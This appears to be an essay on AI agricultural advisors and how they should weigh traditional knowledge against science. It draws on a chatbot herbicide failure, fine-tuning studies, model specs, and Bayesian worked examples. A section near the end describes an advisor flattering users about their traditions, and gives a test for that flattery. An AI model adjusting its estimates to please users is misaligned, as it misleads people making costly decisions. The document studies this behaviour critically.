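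百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) identifies the chatbot as Doubao. A customer service representative said that Doubao has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the internet. It therefore lacked the vetted collection that the services in Kenya and Bihar use. Web pages can also get a herbicide's name wrong. TechSpot's *Farmer trusted AI after it gave good advice* (2026) calls the herbicide "flusulfasulfaether", apparently a bad translation of its Chinese name, so a farmer who read that warning would not recognise fomesafen on a label.

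The pesticide shop or a local technician would probably have caught the mistake if Wu had described the plan to them. Anhui has a farm-advice hotline, and technicians based in its townships can visit fields. The shop and the technicians explained what went wrong after the crop had died, when the answer was easier to see, but it is basic knowledge in their trade that fomesafen is for soya.

Formal science agreed with the local experts in this case, and the chatbot's advice matched neither. A fact sheet from Oklahoma State University lists only products containing clethodim, a grass killer, for spraying sesame that has already come up, so it gives no support for fomesafen. This guidance is American, and Chinese rules may differ.

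Wu was sceptical at first but came to trust the chatbot after a year or so of useful answers about sowing, fertiliser and pesticides. A survey in June would probably have recorded Wu as a satisfied user. But a slightly wrong fertiliser dose seldom does visible harm, so good results with fertiliser were weak evidence that the chatbot could choose a herbicide for a whole field. *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that Wu had never noticed the line at the top of the chat warning that answers might be wrong and needed checking. Even if Wu had noticed it, a warning attached to every answer would not have shown Wu that this one was unusually risky.

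### Having an officer check the advice

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in Ghana with checks that might have stopped Wu's plan. Software compares each draft answer about pests with a database of registered pesticides and the crops and growth stages they are for. A local extension officer then approves or corrects the draft before the farmer sees it.

If 1,000 farmers each asked ten questions a season and an officer spent three minutes checking each answer, the work would take 500 hours. The system therefore stores approved answers and reuses them when the crop, pest and growth stage match and the location and damage are similar enough. In tests it reused answers for about 60% of questions, which would cut the officer's work to roughly 200 hours. But if an officer approves a mistake, the system can repeat it on other farms.

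In those tests, 94% of answers followed every safety rule. However, the 1,240 questions were simulated and a language model marked the answers, though its judgements agreed fairly well with experts'. Li and colleagues also surveyed 30 officers and 36 farmers, but on crop protection they asked what people believed had happened to their yields.

The database check could also exclude local practices. An unregistered homemade spray may fail the check even if it is harmless and works. An officer who knows the spray could add it back if the rules allow it.

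### What fine-tuning changed

Digital Green has tried to improve its advisor, FarmerChat, by training language models further on checked answers. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, report the results. Farming experts corrected answers to 11,966 questions about crops in Bihar, and the researchers split these answers into single facts, such as how much fertiliser to apply and when. They scored each model's answers on two measures:

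recall = reference facts that the answer includes ÷ all reference facts

precision = facts in the answer that match the reference ÷ all facts in the answer

| Training of GPT-4o Mini | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 26.2% | 64.3% |
| 12,000 expert-checked examples | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| 62,000 mixed examples | 23.6% | 54.9% |
| 130,000 mixed examples | 43.8% | 66.2% |

Many of the mixed examples were generated with help from language models. Adding a moderate number of them erased the gain in recall from the expert-checked answers, but adding far more restored most of it.

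Four agronomists, who did not know which model had written each answer, preferred the model fine-tuned on checked answers to the original in 203 of 308 cases (66%). On 200 questions about pesticides, the fine-tuned model contradicted the experts about three times and the original about six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers work for Digital Green and were testing its product, on models that are now old. They did not compare fine-tuning with retrieving documents.

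Singh and colleagues accept the lower precision because they think leaving out a dose or a safety precaution is riskier than adding a slightly inaccurate recommendation. That may be true on average, but the opposite was true of Wu's plan. The fomesafen in the plan killed the crop, whereas leaving it out would have left some weeds standing.

Precision also depends on what the experts put in the reference. Suppose an answer contains ten facts. Five match the reference, three describe a local practice that works but isn't in the reference, and two are false. The answer's precision is 50%, although 80% of its facts are true. Training a model to score well on this measure would teach it to leave the local practice out.

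Local practices can disappear from the training data as well. The researchers scored each machine-generated fact partly on how well it agreed with authoritative sources and discarded those with low scores. This removes many errors, but it could also remove a sound practice that no authority has described. The experts who corrected answers, some of whom train leading farmers, could add local details. They also kept both answers when there were legitimate alternatives, such as organic and chemical treatments. But they gave priority to common questions, so a practice from a few villages would seldom come up.

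The trained model did best on irrigation and worst on harvest timing, which depends on the variety, the weather and the market. A farmer in the field already has much of that information.

### Yields in a simulator

There is little evidence yet on whether these services improve harvests, which would matter more to a farmer than recall or precision. When Collis and colleagues published their report in January 2026, their partners were still preparing trials of how the services affect yields and livelihoods. Randomised trials had tested Digital Green's earlier video advice, and experiments in East Africa had found that text messages had modest effects at low cost, but these studies did not measure the effects of conversations with a language model.

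Balasubramaniam and colleagues simulated maize yields in Mandya, a dry district in southern India. Their AI system wrote a plan for the season, ran it through a crop simulator and revised it based on the result. Under the weather from 2015 to 2024, simulated yields averaged 8,110 kg per hectare with the standard published advice and 9,262 kg, or 14% more, with the best version of the AI system.

Real farms would probably gain less. One version of the system planned badly for the 2019 drought, then planned the same season again after the simulation showed that the crop had run short of water, which no farmer can do. The comparison also had farmers following the published schedule exactly every year, though real farmers may well change the plan when the rains fail. And the simulator scored yield without subtracting costs, so a plan could score well by using more manure than a farmer could afford.

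A field trial could assign some villages to the advisor and others to their usual sources of advice, then weigh the harvests and record income and spending. It should run for several seasons, since advice that is profitable in a wet year may lose money in a dry one.

### Asking farmers what they see

Advisory services already collect a lot of what farmers say, mostly as questions. Digital Green has used more than 2.2 million of these questions to decide which answers its experts should check. A farmer who asks whether to plant when the termites fly has also reported a local sign, but a service that records only the question cannot tell whether the sign works.

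In the rain studies in northern Ghana, farmers recorded their forecasts on a phone app and then measured the rain. In conservation, CyberTracker, software that Louis Liebenberg developed with trackers in southern Africa, lets people record tracks and sightings by tapping pictures, so they don't need to be able to read. These tools collect observations and do not give advice, but an AI advisor could use the records if they included the date, the place and what happened next.

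Advisory services could also help with SEVA's problem by testing cheap, low-risk practices among their users. Suppose 200 volunteers each store two sacks of beans and toss a coin to decide which one gets ash. If the sack with ash has fewer damaged beans on 120 of the 200 farms, the ash probably helps, because a useless treatment would do that well only about 0.3% of the time. Volunteers who expect the ash to work might undercount the damage in that sack, so someone who doesn't know which sack has ash should do the counting.

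### Knowledge that communities withhold

Some communities don't want their knowledge in an AI advisor. They may fear that a company will profit from a remedy without paying them, that poachers will learn where a rare animal lives, or that outsiders will use a ceremony's plants without following its rules. The first fear has a basis. In 1995 two researchers in Mississippi obtained a US patent on using turmeric to heal wounds, which people in India had done for centuries. The patent office cancelled it after an Indian government research council produced older published descriptions of this use.

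The patent failed because those descriptions were already public. But publishing a remedy also lets anyone use it, so a community has to choose between that risk and the risk that someone else will patent an unpublished remedy. India later built a database of traditional medicine and gave patent offices access on condition that they kept its contents confidential.

The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, explain why that choice should belong to the community. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and their lands, and should have the authority to decide how others use it. People who work with the data are responsible for showing how it supports Indigenous peoples, and should put those peoples' rights and wellbeing first at every stage. The Alliance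 published the principles in response to an open data movement that focused mainly on making data easy to find and reuse.

Permission to record a practice doesn't cover every other use of it in an AI advisor. A healer who described a remedy to a visiting researcher may not have agreed to let a company train a model on it, and one person may have no right to agree for the whole community. Developers can delete a document from the collection that an advisor searches, or limit who sees it, but removing what a model has learned in training is much harder. A community that might change its mind therefore has good reason to refuse training even if it allows retrieval.

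An advisor that respects such refusals chooses to work with incomplete sources, and it can infer even less than usual from finding nothing about a remedy. Suppose healers let outsiders publish 5% of the remedies that work and 10% of those that don't, because they guard the best ones. If the advisor initially gave a remedy a 50% chance of working, not finding it in its sources would raise that chance to about 51%.

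## Rules an AI advisor could follow

An AI with incomplete sources still has to advise the farmer on when to plant. It could follow one of three rules drawn from arguments about mines, schools and research: defer to published science, give different knowledge systems equal standing, or judge each claim by how reliable its source is on that question. These arguments were not about AI, so applying them to an AI advisor takes some extrapolation.

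### Science first

In the mid-1990s the Canadian government told a panel reviewing a proposed diamond mine in the Northwest Territories to consider traditional knowledge and science equally. Frances Widdowson and Albert Howard objected in the magazine *Policy Options* in 1996 and later in their book *Disrobing the Aboriginal Industry* (2008). They thought governments were mixing practical observations with spiritual beliefs, and that nobody could check the beliefs or was willing to challenge them.

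In July 2021, seven professors at the University of Auckland wrote to the *New Zealand Listener* about a government working group's proposal to give Māori knowledge parity with other kinds of knowledge in schools. The professors agreed that Indigenous knowledge matters for culture, local practice and policy, but wrote that in discovering universal truths it "falls far short of what we can define as science itself". Their letter was about schools, and they might not want an AI advisor to ignore what a farmer knows about local conditions.

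An advisor could follow published science unless somebody has tested the local claim. Trials and surveys exist largely to catch mistakes that people make when they rely on memory, and most untested remedies fail. An advisor can't visit the elders to ask how they know. It may also serve millions of people, so a simple rule that outsiders can inspect could be safer than judgement that is usually better but sometimes disastrous. A community with a good practice can still get it accepted by having it tested.

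The best objection to this rule is that scientists have often not studied the farmer's question. The advisor may apply a finding from elsewhere, as British officials did when they applied results from lowland clay to Cumbrian peat. Defenders can reply that the advisor should admit that nobody knows. That would have prevented the mistake in Cumbria, but it still treats every untested report as worthless. Few people have the money to run a test, and villagers' reports about which animals live nearby were informative before any camera confirmed them. The rule is much better suited to medicines that could do slow, hidden harm.

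### Equal standing

Linda Tuhiwai Smith, a Māori scholar, argued in *Decolonizing Methodologies* (1999) that researchers had long taken Indigenous peoples' knowledge, sorted it into their own categories and judged it. She wants Indigenous peoples to set the questions and control the research. Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, points out that scientists tend to value Indigenous knowledge as a supplement to their data, but Indigenous peoples also use it to govern themselves and plan for the future. Neither scholar rejects science or holds that every traditional claim is true.

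An advisor following this rule would present the elders' knowledge and the forecast side by side, as in the multiple evidence base approach, without using one to approve the other. The strongest reason is that whoever designs a test also decides what counts as success. Suppose farmers who follow the forecast harvest ten sacks of maize in nine years out of ten and nothing in the tenth, while those who follow the elders harvest eight sacks every year. A trial that compares average harvests would favour the forecast, nine sacks to eight, but a family that needs six sacks to get through the year would do better following the elders. Approval is also usually one-sided, since nobody asks elders to approve a forecast before an advisor quotes it.

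But if the elders expect early rain and the forecasters expect late rain, an advisor that refuses to compare them gives the farmer two contradictory answers and no help in choosing. Supporters can reply that the choice belongs to the farmer, who has to live with the result. They can also accept checking both predictions against the actual rainfall, because using a rain gauge does not make science the judge of tradition. This is a good reply, but it allows people to track how often each source is right, which is most of what the case-by-case rule requires. Smith's and Whyte's arguments remain strong on who should choose the outcomes to measure and who may use the knowledge.

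### Case by case

In *Philosophy of Ethnobiology* (2020), David Ludwig and Charbel El-Hani describe knowledge systems as partially overlapping. Two groups may share some methods, categories and values but differ on others. A fisher and a biologist might recognise the same species and both estimate its numbers from catches, but disagree about whether a spirit owns the mangroves. They can check each other's claims about the fish, but if the biologist restates the belief about the spirit as a conservation rule, some of what the fisher meant will be lost.

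The case-by-case rule adds probabilities to Ludwig and El-Hani's account, which has none, for factual questions where the two systems overlap. It weights each source by its reliability on the question. This fits the evidence better than a fixed ranking of sources. For example, the murre hunters in Greenland were right about the decline but mostly wrong about its cause.

Critics can object that an advisor seldom knows how reliable a source is, so its "judgement" may be little more than habits it learned in training, such as favouring official names and repeated text. The advisor could then put science first without saying so.

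That is a serious risk, though the other rules also contain estimates of reliability. The science-first rule gives every untested report a likelihood ratio of 1, and a rule that grants both kinds of knowledge equal standing can easily end up giving them equal weight. An advisor that states its estimates at least lets people correct them, and developers can reduce some of the effect of repetition through training. But the objection succeeds if the advisor doesn't disclose its weights and nobody compares its answers with what happened.

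### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but thinks rules make more sense when mistakes would be severe. It wants Claude to offer "real information based on our specific situation" and to avoid excessive caution driven by fear of liability, which can keep local practices out of a farm chatbot. It also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even if official scientific or government bodies disagree.

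That is closer to the case-by-case rule than to science first. It would let a model side with the Cumbrian farmers against the ministry, but a model with poor judgement could also use it to side with a crank.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was closer to a science-first approach. It told models to emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support" on factual questions and, where people disagreed, to give each view attention in proportion to its evidence and level of acceptance. Acceptance is an awkward measure of local knowledge, because if only the 400 people in a valley know a sign of rain, hardly anyone else can accept or reject it.

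In the same version, models were supposed to present less mainstream traditions with context and respect. One example is about the jirga, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why people value these councils and mentions criticism of their rulings. Models could also explain that a practice had no evidence behind it, as long as they did not condemn it wholesale.

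OpenAI wanted models to express doubt when it should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could have serious consequences. But by default, models were to use phrases like "I think" and avoid percentages. This suits most conversations, but "it might rain early" could mean a chance of 25% or 45%, and that difference would decide whether some farmers wait or plant.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the guidance around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), they include honesty about a model's uncertainty and strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new passage describes a tension between following instructions too literally and deciding for users what they "really" want. OpenAI wants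 the model to raise overlooked consequences and then leave the decision to the user.

Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the older guidance on evidence probably still reflects OpenAI's intentions fairly well, though particular lines may have changed. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A case in which elders disagree with a forecast would be a useful hard example to add.

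This guidance covers respect for traditions and support for scientific findings, but none of it explains how to weigh traditional knowledge as evidence. A model that tries to follow it could speak warmly about the elders while giving their report no weight.

Models also do not always follow the documents. In OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Spec, later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80 per cent range (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

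### Answering the farmer

In the farmer's case, the elders' report raised the chance of early rains from 40% to 60%, and the forecast then lowered it to 45%. Those changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 2.25 for the elders and about 0.55 for the forecast. The rules lead to different answers:

| Rule | Answer | Chance of early rains |
|---|---|---|
| Science first | The forecast points to late rain, so wait. Nobody has tested the elders' signs. | 27% |
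| Equal standing | The elders expect early rain and the forecasters expect late rain. The decision is yours. | None given |
| Case by case | Late rain is slightly more likely. Whether to plant depends on what a mistake would cost you. | 45% |

Suppose that planting now earns the farmer an extra $60 if the rains are early and loses $30 of seed and labour if they are late. By the same calculation as for the hunting quota, planting now pays on average if the chance of early rains is above a threshold of 30 ÷ (30 + 60), or 33%. At a 45% chance, it gains $10.50 on average, while at 27% it loses $6, so the science-first and case-by-case rules give opposite advice. If a failed planting cost $90 instead, the threshold would be 60% and both rules would favour waiting. If the threshold is outside the range of 27% to 45%, the farmer doesn't need to settle how much to trust the elders.

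A good answer under the case-by-case rule might read like this:

> I'd put the chance of early rain this year at about 45%, so late rain is slightly more likely. In your district the rains come early in about four years out of ten. The weather service's seasonal forecast points to a late start, but it covers the whole region and I don't know how well it has done in your valley. From the forecast alone, I'd have said 27%. You told me the elders expect early rain because the acacias flowered early. That raised my estimate, but I'm guessing by how much, because I found no record of how often the sign has been right. The sign could be useful even though I don't know why the flowers would come before the rain. Have you seen the flowers yourself, or did you hear about them? Do you remember years when the trees flowered early and the rain came late? Your answers could change my estimate. If you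 have to decide today, you could plant a third of the field and keep the rest of your seed until the ground is properly wet. If losing even that third would be too much for you, I'd wait.

The farmer can see what the estimate would be without the elders, and can adjust it if the advisor has given them too much or too little weight. The first question is for checking the observation, and the second is for checking its link with rain. If the farmer remembers several years when the sign failed, the advisor might cut the elders' likelihood ratio from 2.25 to 1.2. That would lower the chance of early rain to about 30%, and planting now would no longer pay on average.

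At 45%, the farmer would earn more on average by planting the whole field than by planting a third of it. But with only a third planted, a late start would cost $10 instead of $30, which may matter more to a household with little saved.

The farmer asked for a recommendation, and any recommendation to plant or wait relies on some judgement of the chances. A supporter of equal standing might still dislike seeing the elders' knowledge turned into part of a percentage, but the advisor would have to make that judgement even if it left out the number.

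The answer is also too long for a phone call. Over the phone, the advisor could give the estimate, mention that the elders and the forecast disagree, suggest planting a third, and ask about the flowers. It could explain its reasons if the farmer wanted them.

### When a 20% chance is worth taking

An advisor can believe two claims equally and give opposite advice about them. Suppose an elder recommends coating seed with a plant extract. The treatment costs $5 and has a 20% chance of saving $60 worth of crops:

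expected gain = 0.20 × $60 − $5 = $7

The farmer should try the extract, even though it will probably fail. It would be worth trying at any chance of success above about 8%. This assumes the extract is otherwise harmless. If it also had a 10% chance of ruining $80 worth of seed, the expected gain of $7 would become an expected loss of $1.

Suppose a herbal remedy has a 20% chance of curing a serious illness, and surgery has an 80% chance. The remedy is as likely to work as the seed treatment, but it is a poor substitute for surgery because surgery is four times as likely to cure the patient.

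Patients may ask about trying the remedy first and having surgery if it fails. Whether that makes sense depends on how much harm the delay does. The remedy alone would cure 20% of patients. If surgery still cured 80% of the rest after the delay, 84% would be cured in total. If the delay cut surgery's success rate to 75%, the total would be 80%, the same as with immediate surgery. If the rate fell any further, more patients would die than with immediate surgery. Taking the remedy alongside surgery might avoid the delay, but some herbs increase bleeding, so the surgeon needs to know about it.

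The advisor should give the chance of success as 20% for both the extract and the remedy. It should explain that the remedy might work, but that surgery is four times as likely to. This is more honest than calling the remedy worthless to frighten the patient into surgery. It is probably also more persuasive, because a patient who discovered the exaggeration would have a reason to doubt what the advisor said about surgery.

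Scientific recommendations should be handled the same way. An insecticide that works on 90% of farms is a bad purchase if it costs more than the damage the insects do. The science-first rule is easier to defend as a guide to what an advisor should recommend than as a guide to what it should believe. An advisor can think that an untested remedy has some chance of working and still refuse to recommend it in place of a proven treatment.

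### Flattering a tradition

People are often proud of what their grandparents taught them, and an advisor could please them by agreeing. Askell and colleagues write that being helpful does not mean "pleasing the user", and they worry that a model that valued helpfulness for its own sake might become obsequious. OpenAI was more precise in 2025, asking that the facts in an answer stay the same however the user phrases the question.

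A farmer's message may contain both an opinion and evidence. "I trust the elders" describes the farmer's attitude and should not change the advisor's estimate of the chance of early rain. "The acacias flowered three weeks early" is an observation, and it should change the estimate if early flowering is correlated with early rain. Training a model to ignore everything users believe could also teach it to ignore what they have seen.

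Developers can test an advisor for flattery by sending it the same facts in messages that express different attitudes. One message might praise the elders' sign of early rain, another might mock it, and a third might only report it. If the advisor puts the chance of early rain at 60% for the admirer and 30% for the mocker, the 30-point gap comes from flattery, since the evidence is identical. The test should include mockers because an advisor can also flatter people who look down on tradition.

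Flattery is most dangerous in medicine. Someone with type 1 diabetes who asks whether a family tea could replace insulin needs a plain "no", because people with this disease die without insulin. The advisor can still be polite about the tea and the person who taught the patient to make it, and could add that the tea is fine as a drink, if that is true.

An advisor can also be too polite to ask questions. Elders question one another about what they saw and where, and an outsider who praises everything they say is not treating them as knowledgeable. It would be more respectful to ask how often a sign they rely on has failed.

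### Claims that borrow the name of tradition

Companies and politicians also appeal to tradition. In 2020 the Indian company Patanjali launched Coronil, tablets made from Ayurvedic herbs, as a cure for COVID-19. Madagascar's president, Andry Rajoelina, promoted a herbal drink containing sweet wormwood for the same disease, and asked whether people would doubt it so much if it had come from Europe. His question about prejudice was fair, but it wasn't evidence that the drink worked. COVID-19 was only months old, so nobody could have learned from the herbs' long history whether they cured it.

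The word "traditional" on a label is weak evidence that a product has a real history of use. Suppose 90% of sellers whose product has such a history advertise it as traditional, and so do 80% of those whose product has none. Seeing the word then multiplies the odds that the history is real by only about 1.1. An advisor would learn more by asking who used the product before the company sold it, for which illness, and in what dose. It should also ask who profits, as it would with a drug trial funded by the manufacturer.

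A recent claim can also be true. If a remedy turns out to be only five years old, it loses whatever support a long history would have given it, but any other evidence for it still counts.

The opposite mistake is to call a real tradition a fraud because it is politically convenient for the people who claim it. In the 1990s a group of Ngarrindjeri women in South Australia opposed a bridge to Hindmarsh Island, saying that the place had a sacred meaning they could not reveal to men. Other Ngarrindjeri women said they had never heard of this. A royal commission concluded in 1995 that the claim had been invented to stop the bridge. In 2001, after the bridge had opened, a federal judge who had heard evidence from women who did not testify to the commission, John von Doussa, was not satisfied that anyone had invented the claim.

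The other women's statements were weaker evidence of fabrication than they seemed. If the knowledge was real but only one woman in ten held it, 90% of the women would honestly say they had not heard of it. If somebody had made it up, everyone except the inventors would say the same. Each statement is therefore about 0.9 times as likely if the knowledge was real as if it was invented, although many independent statements would add up, and a denial from someone who should have known would count for more. An advisor that can't question any of these women should report that they disagree and not call either side dishonest.
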